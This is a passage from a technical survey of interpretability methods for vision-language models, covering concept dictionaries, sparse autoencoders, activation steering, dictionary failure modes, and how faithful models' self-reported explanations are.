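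In LLaVA, each image token corresponds to a patch, so a user can also see where a concept is active by taking the dot product of uₖ with each image token at the same layer. This produces a heatmap for a concept such as "long hair" rather than for "dog" as a whole.

### How well the words fit

Parekh and colleagues measured how well the words for each test photo's most active concept matched the photo, mainly with CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text. They used the scores of random words as a floor and those of the reference captions as a ceiling. Word overlap is the average share of one concept's words that also appear among another's, so lower values mean more distinct concepts. The "simple" baseline uses the longest vectors in Z as its concepts, without any learning, and assigns each test photo to the nearest one.

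| Method | CLIPScore, "dog" | CLIPScore, 30 other nouns | Word overlap, "dog" | Word overlap, 30 other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.516 | – | – |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| Simple baseline | 0.546 | 0.626 | 0.371 | 0.443 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.631 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| Reference captions | 0.783 | 0.763 | – | – |

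For "dog", Semi-NMF's score is about a third of the way from that of random words to that of reference captions, and for the 30 other nouns it is a little under halfway. Its lead over K-means on "dog" is not statistically significant, and K-means is slightly ahead on the other nouns. On "bus", the simple baseline scored 0.667 and Semi-NMF 0.634, a significant difference. The argument for Semi-NMF therefore depends on its concepts sharing fewer words than those of K-means. Half the words in a typical K-means concept for "dog" also appear in any other, so a user who reads all 20 concepts learns little from each new one. CLIPScore doesn't penalise this repetition, because words that suit any bus will match every photo of a bus. PCA's concepts have almost no overlap, but their words fit the photos poorly.

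DePALM's image encoder and the score both came from CLIP, which might have inflated the results. Parekh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two encoders trained without text, and the scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602. The gain was smaller on LLaVA, where Semi-NMF scored 0.595 for "dog" against 0.537 for random words. The overlap there was 0.149.

All these results come from layer 31, the last before the unembedding. In the early layers, the decoded words fitted a concept's pictures no better than random words did, and the match improved noticeably only around layers 20 to 25. The photos already formed sensible groups before that, so the concepts may have existed without being readable through the logit lens, a limit that *PatchLens* (2026) also describes. This limit may be worse for images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that a bicycle in a picture has no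 token of its own, unlike the word "bicycle" in a text prompt. The paper predicts that the concept will be spread over more vocabulary tokens, including words for related things such as riders and roads. A short list of decoded words may therefore give only part of a concept's meaning, or name something that usually accompanies it.

Semi-NMF has since had some success on text-only models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied it to activations inside the feed-forward networks of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. A language model described each concept from the texts that activated it most, then wrote sentences that did and did not express it. More than three quarters of the concepts activated more strongly on the sentences meant to express them. When the researchers strengthened concepts to change what the models wrote,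 Semi-NMF did better than publicly available sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

### Why this does not yet explain the output

Parekh and colleagues say plainly that their aim is to understand the model's representation and not to interpret its output. To explain why the model wrote "dog", one would have to add an estimate of each concept's importance. At the last layer, the reason is easy to see. If w is the row of the unembedding matrix for "dog" and r is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

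logit of "dog" = Σ vₖ (w · uₖ) + w · r

A concept's contribution to the logit is its weight vₖ multiplied by w · uₖ, which measures how strongly the concept vector points toward "dog". Suppose "long hair" has a weight of 1.5 and a dot product of 0.1, while "puppy" has a weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 2. CoX-LMM would list "long hair" first because its weight is larger, although "long hair" adds 0.15 to the logit and "puppy" adds 1. The last term can also be large, since r may account for nearly half of the activation's squared size. At earlier layers, the logit can't be split into this sum, because the remaining layers transform the vector before the model picks a word.

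Because the model wrote "dog" for every photo in Z, the method mainly finds ways in which dog photos differ from one another, such as colour and hair length. If nearly every photo shows a snout, "snout" is unlikely to become a separate concept, even though it might be the main reason the model wrote "dog" and not "cat". The dictionary is therefore better suited to showing which kinds of dog the model distinguishes than to explaining why it wrote "dog".

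*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) estimates how important each concept is to a generative model's output. A contrastive model first labels images with concepts from a large list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The method then builds a concept activation vector for each concept inside the generative model and ranks the concepts by how sensitive the output is to a change along each vector. This measures influence directly, but it again depends on a word list.

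### Tracking what fine-tuning changes

Describing the representation is useful in itself for comparing two versions of a model. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues compared LLaVA before and after further training on image descriptions. They used three sets of descriptions selected by keyword: about 21,000 that mention colours, 27,000 that mention places and 5,000 that mention sentiments. For each version, they collected the activations behind a given word, as in CoX-LMM, and extracted 20 concepts. They chose K-means over Semi-NMF because K-means concepts are averages, which are easy to add and subtract.

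To see what had changed, Khayatan and colleagues paired each original concept with the nearest concept in the fine-tuned model and counted the decoded words that the two shared. Some concepts kept their theme and became more specialised, while others changed completely. After training on places, for example, new concepts for "bus" included words such as "district" and "crossing", which were not among the training keywords. In a separate run on an OPT-based captioner, the two hot-dog concepts drifted less than the concepts for actual dogs.

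They then tested whether a simple shift could turn the old concepts into the new ones. For a photo m, let aₘ be its activation in the original model and bₘ its activation in the fine-tuned one. The shift for concept k is the average change over the photos in its group:

Δₖ = average of (bₘ − aₘ), and the shifted concept is uₖ + αΔₖ

Across 14 words of interest, with α = 1, most shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned model's concepts than the unshifted ones did. Khayatan and colleagues describe the recovery as partial. In an earlier version of the paper, they used the OPT-based model and reported that many concepts overlapped by close to 100%.

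In K-means, uₖ is the average of aₘ over the group, so uₖ + Δₖ is the average of bₘ over the same photos. The experiment therefore tests only whether photos that formed a group before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards. That would explain why recovery was better when the photos in a group had moved in a consistent direction, with a correlation of 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments. Computing the shifts requires running the fine-tuned model, so the method can describe what fine-tuning did but can't predict it.

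### Steering with differences between averages

Khayatan and colleagues also used such differences to change what a model writes without training it. To turn "yes" into "no", they averaged the last-layer activations for each answer and added the difference between the averages to the activations for every question. The table shows the results on about 5,000 questions about images. Each accuracy figure covers only the relevant type of question (yes/no, number or other).

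| Intended change | Original answer | Target answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes → No | −828 | +828 | 90.8% | 69.0% |
| 1 → 3 | −215 | +144 | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| White → Black | −98 | +441 | 71.1% | 58.4% |

The "yes" vector was fairly specific, since accuracy on the other question types fell by only about two percentage points. The "black" vector was less so, because it produced 441 more "black" answers but removed only 98 "white" ones, so most of the new answers must have replaced something else. Adding a fixed vector at the last layer is nearly the same as adding a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the picture shows. These edits are therefore weak evidence about how the model arrives at "white", and steering earlier layers would be a stronger test.

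In longer texts, the edits changed the emphasis. When the researchers steered captions toward colours, the number that mentioned colours rose from 1,309 to 2,561. The number that mentioned sentiments rose from 2 to 48 when they steered toward those instead. At strengths well above α = 1, the quality of the captions collapsed, and the model sometimes just repeated one or two words.

The researchers chose the sets of answers or captions that these vectors came from. Another experiment tested whether concepts found by K-means could help replace gendered words such as "man" with neutral ones such as "person". One approach added a single vector, the difference between the averages for neutral and gendered captions. The other divided each set of captions into concepts and moved each gendered concept toward its nearest neutral one. In LLaVA, the single vector made 232 of 794 gendered captions neutral,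 while the concept-specific vectors made 632 neutral. The concept-specific vectors also did better in two other models, but converted fewer than 40% of the captions there. This is the study's best evidence that dividing activations into concepts gives finer control than using one overall average.

A dictionary learned for one word does not carry over to another. "Long hair" in the dictionary for "dog" and "long hair" in the dictionary for "cat" are separate vectors, and the method does not link them. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* avoids this restriction by starting with sparse autoencoders trained on the text-only model LLaMA-3.1-8B. It continues training them on activations from LLaVA-More, a vision-language model built on LLaMA, and looks for concepts that appeared or changed direction as the model learned to process images.

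## Training a sparse autoencoder to get a general set of concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns concepts from a model's activations on a large and varied collection of inputs, so a single dictionary of concepts can be used for "dog", "bus" and any other output. The units of the autoencoder's hidden layer are called latents, and only a few are active at a time. Training requires no word list or labels, but each latent is only a candidate concept until someone has named and tested it.

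### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest candidates for concepts would be the model's own neurons, the individual numbers in an activation vector. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

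The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans several neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, "phone" = (0.8, 0.6), "ruler" = (0.8, −0.6) and "parrot" = (−1, 0). The first neuron has the value 0.8 for both a phone and a ruler, but taking the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction distinguishes them. For a picture of a phone, the dot products are 1 for "phone", 0.28 for "ruler" and −0.8 for "parrot". The 0.28 is interference, which arises because the "phone" and "ruler" directions are not perpendicular. A threshold of 0.3 would remove it.

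This arrangement works only if few concepts occur together. If a picture contains both a phone and a parrot, the activation is (−0.2, 0.6), and each concept's dot product falls from 1 to 0.2. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so concepts interfere with each other much less.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes

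z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c) and ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc compares the activation with one learned pattern per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The vector z holds the strength of each latent. The columns of W_dec are the concept vectors, which the decoder multiplies by these strengths and adds up to get the reconstruction ĥ. In the original version, training minimises

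‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The training loss has the same two terms as in SpLiCE and Semi-NMF, a reconstruction error and a penalty on the total weight. Those methods solve an optimisation problem for each new activation, while a trained encoder produces the weights in one step. This makes it practical to process millions of tokens, but the encoder may miss a concept that a full optimisation would find.

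The original version uses ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero. One drawback is shrinkage, which means that latents that should be active come out too weak. To suppress the false 0.28 for "ruler", the encoder needs an offset of −0.3, which also lowers "phone" from 1 to 0.7, so the reconstruction is too short. The penalty also causes shrinkage. JumpReLU avoids shrinkage by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving larger ones unchanged. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. With k = 1, it would keep "phone" at 1 and reconstruct the activation exactly. Choosing k is also easier than choosing λ, because k directly sets how many latents can be active.

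TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, for every input, although a picture of a white wall needs fewer than a street scene. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the largest values across a whole training batch, with an average of k per input. Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two pictures, a plain one with latent values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and a busy one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. TopK keeps the two largest values from each picture, including the plain one's 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, one from the plain picture and three from the busy one.

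*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) compared these methods on 600,000 vectors from four models, including CLIP. At equal sparsity, the sparse autoencoders reconstructed the vectors better than Semi-NMF did. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other variants, and BatchTopK and TopK both needed less tuning.

Matryoshka autoencoders change the reconstruction term of the loss instead. The latents have a fixed order, and the term sums the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first m latents for a different m. Pach and colleagues set m to 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the latents. Because the earliest latents also have to reconstruct the activation on their own, they should learn broad concepts such as "dog", while later ones learn breeds. In CLIP, this variant separated concepts better than BatchTopK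 at the same width, but its reconstructions explained two or three percentage points less of the variance.

### Where to attach it and which tokens to use

A sparse autoencoder trained on the vision encoder's activations finds concepts in the image regardless of what the user asks, but it can't show which of them the language model uses. One trained on activations from a layer of the language model can cover the image tokens, the prompt and the text generated so far, and it is closer to the output.

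The connector's output lies between the vision encoder and the language model and is harder to interpret with existing tools. Its image tokens enter the language model's space but are distributed differently from word vectors. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, kept the vision encoder and language model frozen and trained a new connector so that autoencoders made for the text-only models Gemma 2 and Llama would work on image tokens. This avoids training a new autoencoder, but the resulting concepts describe a model with a different connector from the one in the model users already have.

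The next choice is which tokens to train on. CLIP's vision encoder produces one summary token for the image and one token for each patch. Pach and colleagues used the summary token for most of their analysis. This gives one vector per image but can't show where a concept appears. For the autoencoder they connected to LLaVA, they used randomly chosen tokens from each image, because LLaVA takes patch tokens as input.

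An autoencoder trained on a language model's activations may fail on images if its training data was only text. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on 100,000 samples of ordinary text with autoencoders trained on 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents that mix text and images. The ones trained on Obelics reconstructed activations better in all three vision-language models tested. In Chameleon-7B, which turns images and text into a single sequence of tokens, the text-only autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than setting all the activations to zero. It activated an average of 24,758 latents at once, compared with 50 for the autoencoder trained on Obelics.

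In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) started from autoencoders for text-only language models and continued training them on 50,000 pairs of images and questions, using text tokens, image tokens or both. They chose the version trained on text tokens alone, which had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. These text tokens came after a picture, so attention had already brought visual information into them, which makes the result compatible with that of Lou and colleagues. Text tokens suit a comparison with the original language model, but locating concepts in the picture requires image tokens.

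### How wide and how sparse

Width is the number of latents, often expressed as a multiple of the activation's length. Pach and colleagues tried multiples from 1 to 64 on CLIP and scored each latent by how similar its activating images were to one another. Even with no more latents than neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original neurons, so much of the benefit comes from sparsity rather than width. Scores rose overall up to a multiple of 4 and then fell, but the number of high-scoring latents kept rising, so a wide autoencoder contains more good concepts along with many more poor ones.

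Wider dictionaries also do not always reconstruct better. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that doubling the width from 131,072 to 262,144 latents did not reduce the loss.

Sparsity involves a clearer trade-off. Pach and colleagues measured reconstruction by R², the share of the variation in CLIP's activations that the reconstruction accounts for. With a Matryoshka autoencoder on CLIP's output, they found:

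| Active latents allowed | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% |
| 20 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 74.9% |

Fewer active latents made the concepts purer, and the researchers chose 20 as a compromise. An explanation with 20 active latents leaves out a third of the variation, and increasing the number to 50 would recover only part of that third.

Reconstruction can look much better inside a language model. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) allowed up to 256 active latents in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and accounted for over 99% of the variance. The two results are hard to compare, since a few unusually large components can dominate the variance in a language model. R² also doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the output, because a rare object can add little to the variance and still determine the answer. And 256 active latents are too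 many for a readable explanation, so a user has to select the few that matter most for a given output.

### Concepts from the vision encoder and the language model

Researchers have chosen quite different settings, as the table shows. For example, *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, another 2026 paper, uses a relatively narrow and sparse dictionary.

| Study | Model and place | Training data | Latents | Active at once |
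|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP, several layers of the vision encoder | ImageNet | 1 to 64 times the activation's length | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, language layer 25 | 779,000 instruction examples | 131,072 | 256 |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, language layer 16 | 100,000 Obelics samples | 65,536 | 193 on average |
| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon-7B, layer 8 | 100,000 Obelics samples | 131,072 | 50 on average |
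| *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-8B, language layer 21 | Synthetic examples | 32,768 | 32 |

In CLIP, Pach and colleagues found latents for koalas, pencils and polka dots, among others, and changing some of them altered what LLaVA wrote. Inside LLaVA-NeXT, Zhang and colleagues found latents for colours, textures, objects, scenes and emotions, including one for happiness that responded to scenes of joy and celebration. In a smaller test at three depths, they measured how well the patches where a latent was active overlapped with the thing it was described as representing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. Later layers may therefore give concepts that are easier to locate, though the test covered only 100 latents.

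Lou and colleagues checked whether their latents pick out the informative parts of a picture. They counted the active latents on each patch and kept only the quarter of patches with the most. The model still classified close to 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, well above its accuracy with randomly chosen patches. They also used the latents to select training examples in which text and image matched well. These results support the idea that the latents track useful content, but they don't show that any single latent has a clear meaning.

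Many latents inside a language model concern text. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 latents in the autoencoder of Zhang and colleagues. They ran the model on questions and answers about pictures. For each latent, they collected the five samples that activated it most through image patches and the five that activated it most through text tokens. A larger model then proposed a visual description and a textual one where it could. If the two were similar enough, the researchers counted the latent as multimodal. Otherwise, they assigned it to whichever kind of input its description fitted better.

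Of the 5,000 latents, 2,291 were classified as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The other 2,107 apparently yielded no usable description. The multimodal count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, falling from 223 at 0.7 to 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The original procedure of Zhang and colleagues, which uses only images, had produced visual descriptions for 1,391 of the same latents. Some latents that seem visual when judged only by images may therefore respond mainly to words.

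None of these studies trained autoencoders on both the vision encoder and the language model and compared them by the same measure. The vision encoder is the more direct place to find the visual details available to a model, but explaining why LLaVA wrote "dog" in answer to a particular prompt requires the language model, where the prompt can affect which concepts are active.

### One concept, two directions

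A dictionary that covers both images and text should ideally have one latent for "dog", active for a photo of a dog and for the word. Even in CLIP, whose training brings matching images and captions together, this rarely happens. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on image and caption vectors together and calculated, for each concept,

modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on captions)

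A score of 1 means only images activate the concept, and 0 means only captions do. In all four models, nearly all the activation came from concepts with scores close to 0 or 1.

However, many of these concept vectors were poor at separating images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step that selects the active latents. Images and captions occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so a latent can get consistently higher values for images and be selected only for them, even if its direction carries little information about the type of input. The researchers then looked for pairs of latents that had similar directions and were active on matching images and captions. For instance, they could link an image concept for surfboards to a group of related caption concepts.

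In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) propose that a further cause is the model itself representing the same concept differently in images and text. They trained separate autoencoders on image and caption vectors. For each of 65 object categories in COCO, they found the latent in each autoencoder that best identified the category. The average cosine distance between the two latents' concept vectors was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Differences between training runs could explain part of this, but the distances were larger than those between two image autoencoders or two text autoencoders.

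The loss then favors learning two latents. Let φ and ψ be the unit-length image and text directions for "dog", and let ρ be their cosine. Two latents can reconstruct both directions exactly. With one latent, the best shared vector lies halfway between them, and each reconstruction loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length, or about 26% when ρ = 0.489. If the dictionary has too few latents, the autoencoder has to merge some directions anyway, and it may merge two different concepts whose directions happen to be close.

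Lee and colleagues therefore keep the autoencoders separate and pair their latents afterwards, based on how often the latents are active on matching images and captions. They compared this with a single shared autoencoder and with two existing penalties that push images and captions toward the same latents. They tested each method by using only the latents' strengths to find the right caption for a COCO image and to classify ImageNet images.

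| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before pairing | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after pairing | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing more than doubled the success rate on captions without worsening reconstruction, although the group-sparse penalty did slightly better on ImageNet. All these accuracies are low, and those on ImageNet are far below those of CLIP's original vectors. *SAVERA*, a November 2026 paper, keeps separate directions in another way, by sharing the encoder but giving each kind of input its own decoder.

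The problem also appears inside language models. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-NeXT's representations of images and text were largely separate but shared more in deeper layers. In a small exploratory experiment on LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found some overlap between the latents most active for pictures of a class and those most active for text about it.

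Liao and colleagues found that a latent in Qwen2.5-VL can be active on both images and text without having the same meaning in each. They used language models to describe what activated each latent in images and in text, and to judge whether the two descriptions matched. They also tested a structured autoencoder, which groups image patches that are close together and attend to one another. It adds two penalties that encourage each latent to specialise in one group and each group to use few latents. In the table, the last two rows are the products of the first pair of rows and the second pair.

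| Share of latents | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described in both images and text, ordinary | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Described in both images and text, structured | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Of these, matching meanings, ordinary | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Of these, matching meanings, structured | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Both and matching, ordinary | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
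| Both and matching, structured | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

The structured version made shared latents somewhat more consistent but left fewer of them, so the overall share of latents with one meaning for images and text rose only at layer 5. It had advantages for images, using 180 to 215 active latents instead of 256 and raising the overlap between latents and patch groups at layer 15 from 0.516 to 0.594. However, the training penalties favor the same kind of patch groups that the overlap score uses, so the higher score is not independent evidence that the concepts match real objects.

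Papadimitriou et al., Lee et al. and Liao et al. agree that training one autoencoder on images and text doesn't ensure that each latent means the same thing in both, but they disagree about the remedy. Lee et al.'s separate dictionaries are safer when accurate concept vectors matter, while a shared dictionary is more convenient when a language model processes image and text tokens in the same layers. With a shared dictionary, a user should look at both the images and the texts that activate a latent before giving it a single name.

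### How a dictionary goes wrong

A sparse autoencoder with a low reconstruction error can still have several faults. One is splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In a vision-language model, a "dog" latent might split into latents for individual breeds, with none left for dogs in general. An explanation of the output "dog" would then list "pug" for one photo and "poodle" for the next, although the model might rely on the same broad concept in both.

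To detect splitting, researchers choose a known concept and find the latent that best predicts it. They then check whether adding more latents improves the prediction. *Tree SAE*, a 2026 paper, counts a concept as split if the added latents raise the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splitting is sometimes welcome. Zhang and colleagues, for example, chose a wide dictionary partly to get more specific concepts.

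Absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary keeps a latent for "dog", but that latent does not activate on some dogs because a narrower latent activates in its place. Suppose "dog" and "pug" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a pug contains one unit of each. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a "pug" latent that includes the dog direction and a "dog" latent that does not activate on pugs. With TopK, using one latent instead of two frees one of the k places.

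The usual test for absorption looks for cases where a probe detects the broad concept, the concept's main latent is inactive, and another latent points in the probe's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 paper, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates may not apply to visual concepts, because the test normally uses the first letter of a word as the concept. But absorption would matter when explaining an output of "dog", because the "dog" latent could be inactive on a pug even though the model had detected a dog. Deleting that latent would also leave the dog direction in the activation. Matryoshka training might reduce absorption, because its first latents must reconstruct the activation without the narrow ones. *C²R*, a June 2026 paper, instead adds a penalty for spreading one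 concept over several latents.

Dead latents never become active, and counting each latent's activations over a large probe set reveals them. Lou and colleagues used dictionaries with 65,536 and 131,072 latents, but only about 30,000 ever became active, which is less than half of the smaller dictionary and less than a quarter of the larger one. A common remedy is an extra loss that uses inactive latents to reconstruct the model's activation, so that they are trained too.

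Another problem is that retraining an autoencoder on the same data can produce different concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 latents on the same activations from SigLIP2, a contrastive model, changing only the random starting values. They matched the concept vectors of each pair of autoencoders one to one and averaged the similarities. The average was only 0.16, where 1 means the two sets of vectors are identical. It was 0.92 for the 512 most active concepts, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Common concepts such as "red" appeared in every run, but rare ones such as "yaks" often did not.

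This is reassuring when summarizing a whole model, but less so when explaining a single output. A wheelchair may appear in few training images and still be the main reason for what the model writes about one photo. One-to-one matching can also exaggerate the instability. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a November 2026 paper, describes how splitting and absorption can give two dictionaries different latents even though their combined contributions are the same. One safeguard is to train several autoencoders and treat a concept found in only one as tentative.

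The Archetypal SAE, which Thomas Fel and others proposed in 2025, also addresses this problem. It requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, so training has less freedom to settle on arbitrary directions.

### Comparing two models

A dictionary can also help show what changed between two versions of a model, as in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. Batra and colleagues extended the approach to the LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5 model families. Starting from an existing dictionary largely avoids the instability between runs, because each latent in the new dictionary develops from a known latent in the old one.

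For each latent, Batra and colleagues calculated the cosine between its old and new concept vectors. They counted a latent as changed if this cosine was among the lowest 25% and the latent was active on visual questions. About 5% of the latents met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. These latents provide a shortlist for closer study. The percentages don't measure how much visual training changed each model, since the first condition selects a quarter of the latents even if all of them moved very little. To find latents involved in spatial reasoning, for example, the researchers looked for changed latents that were active more often on questions about position than on ordinary ones. They then replaced those questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged." About 60% of the candidates stayed active, while the rest had probably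 responded to the wording of the questions.

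## Asking the model which concepts it used

Dictionaries and probes need a model's activations, which outsiders cannot read in closed models such as Gemini or GPT. The simplest alternative is to prompt a generative model to list the visual concepts that led to its answer. This requires no training, and the concepts come with names. But the list is also an output, and the model may not have produced it in the same way as the answer it is supposed to explain.

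### What happens when a prompt requires reasons

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested how well four models explain their image classifications. Each prompt showed labelled photos of two, three or four classes, with one or five examples of each, and asked for the class of a new photo. The photos came from collections of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), textures (DTD), flowers and pet breeds. The instructions told the models to use only what they could see, and asked for one of five kinds of reply. If the classes were "pug" and "beagle", the replies might look like this:

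- Label only: "pug".
- Prose: a short explanation of why the photo shows a pug and not a beagle.
- Features: the shortest sufficient list, such as "flat face" and "curled tail".
- Rules: the features with their values, an IF–THEN rule for each class ("IF face = flat THEN pug"), and a statement of which rule fits.
- Logic: the same sort of evidence in description logic, a formal language for defining classes. For example, Pug ≡ hasVisualFeature(FlatFace) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(CurledTail), where ⊓ means "and".

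Average accuracy fell with each step up in complexity:

| Reply | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and LLaMA 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Prose | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model by total size, accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall drop, and about three-quarters of its loss came with the step from rules to description logic. The other three models lost less than one percentage point on average between the label and description logic, which is within the margin of error. Asking for a sentence or a list of features therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, while a formal language can be too difficult for a small model.

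A separate model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. It received the new photo, the possible classes and the full reply, but not the labelled examples.

| Criterion | Prose | Features | Rules | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions all the important things in the photo | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |
| Mentions only things that are visible | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
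| Counts them correctly | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| Is easy to understand | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
| Is concise | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Is specific | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| Separates the chosen class from the others | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
| Follows the instructions | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Is logically coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |

Three researchers scored 192 of the replies, and their rankings had a correlation above 0.60 with the judge's on six of the nine criteria. Lists of features and rules did best overall. When Qwen3 VL 8B replied in description logic, it scored 1.06 for mentioning what was in the photo, so its replies used the formal notation but had almost no visual content.

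Of all the criteria, how well an explanation separated the chosen class from the others correlated most consistently with correct answers, at 0.30 to 0.35 for prose, features and rules. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had found the distinguishing evidence. However, a wrong answer would tend to score badly on this criterion anyway, because a photo of a beagle contains few features that single out a pug. The judge compared the text with the photo and had no information about what had caused the answer. If a model recognised pugs by the sofas in the example photos but wrote "flat face", it could still get full marks.

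### Checking the reasons against the picture

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed two scores for people who rely on a model but cannot see the image, such as blind users. Visual fidelity measures whether the details in an explanation are really in the picture. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions, answers them from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The method masks the answers wherever they appear in the explanation, and a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another estimates how strongly the masked text P supports each answer:

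contrastiveness = Pr(P implies the model's answer) / Σ Pr(P implies answer a), summed over all possible answers a

In one example, a model given a photo of a building with a clock answered that it was noon. Its explanation cited the clock, without giving the time on it, and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its highest point. Half of the details passed the check, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supported the correct answer, "afternoon", with a probability of 0.72, so contrastiveness was 0.57.

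The researchers tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three collections, using answers from LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. The product of the two scores was on average 0.161 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with a difference of 0.100 for the best earlier measure. On VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photos, the product was slightly lower for GPT-4o's correct answers than for its wrong ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to an answer key that rejects valid answers.

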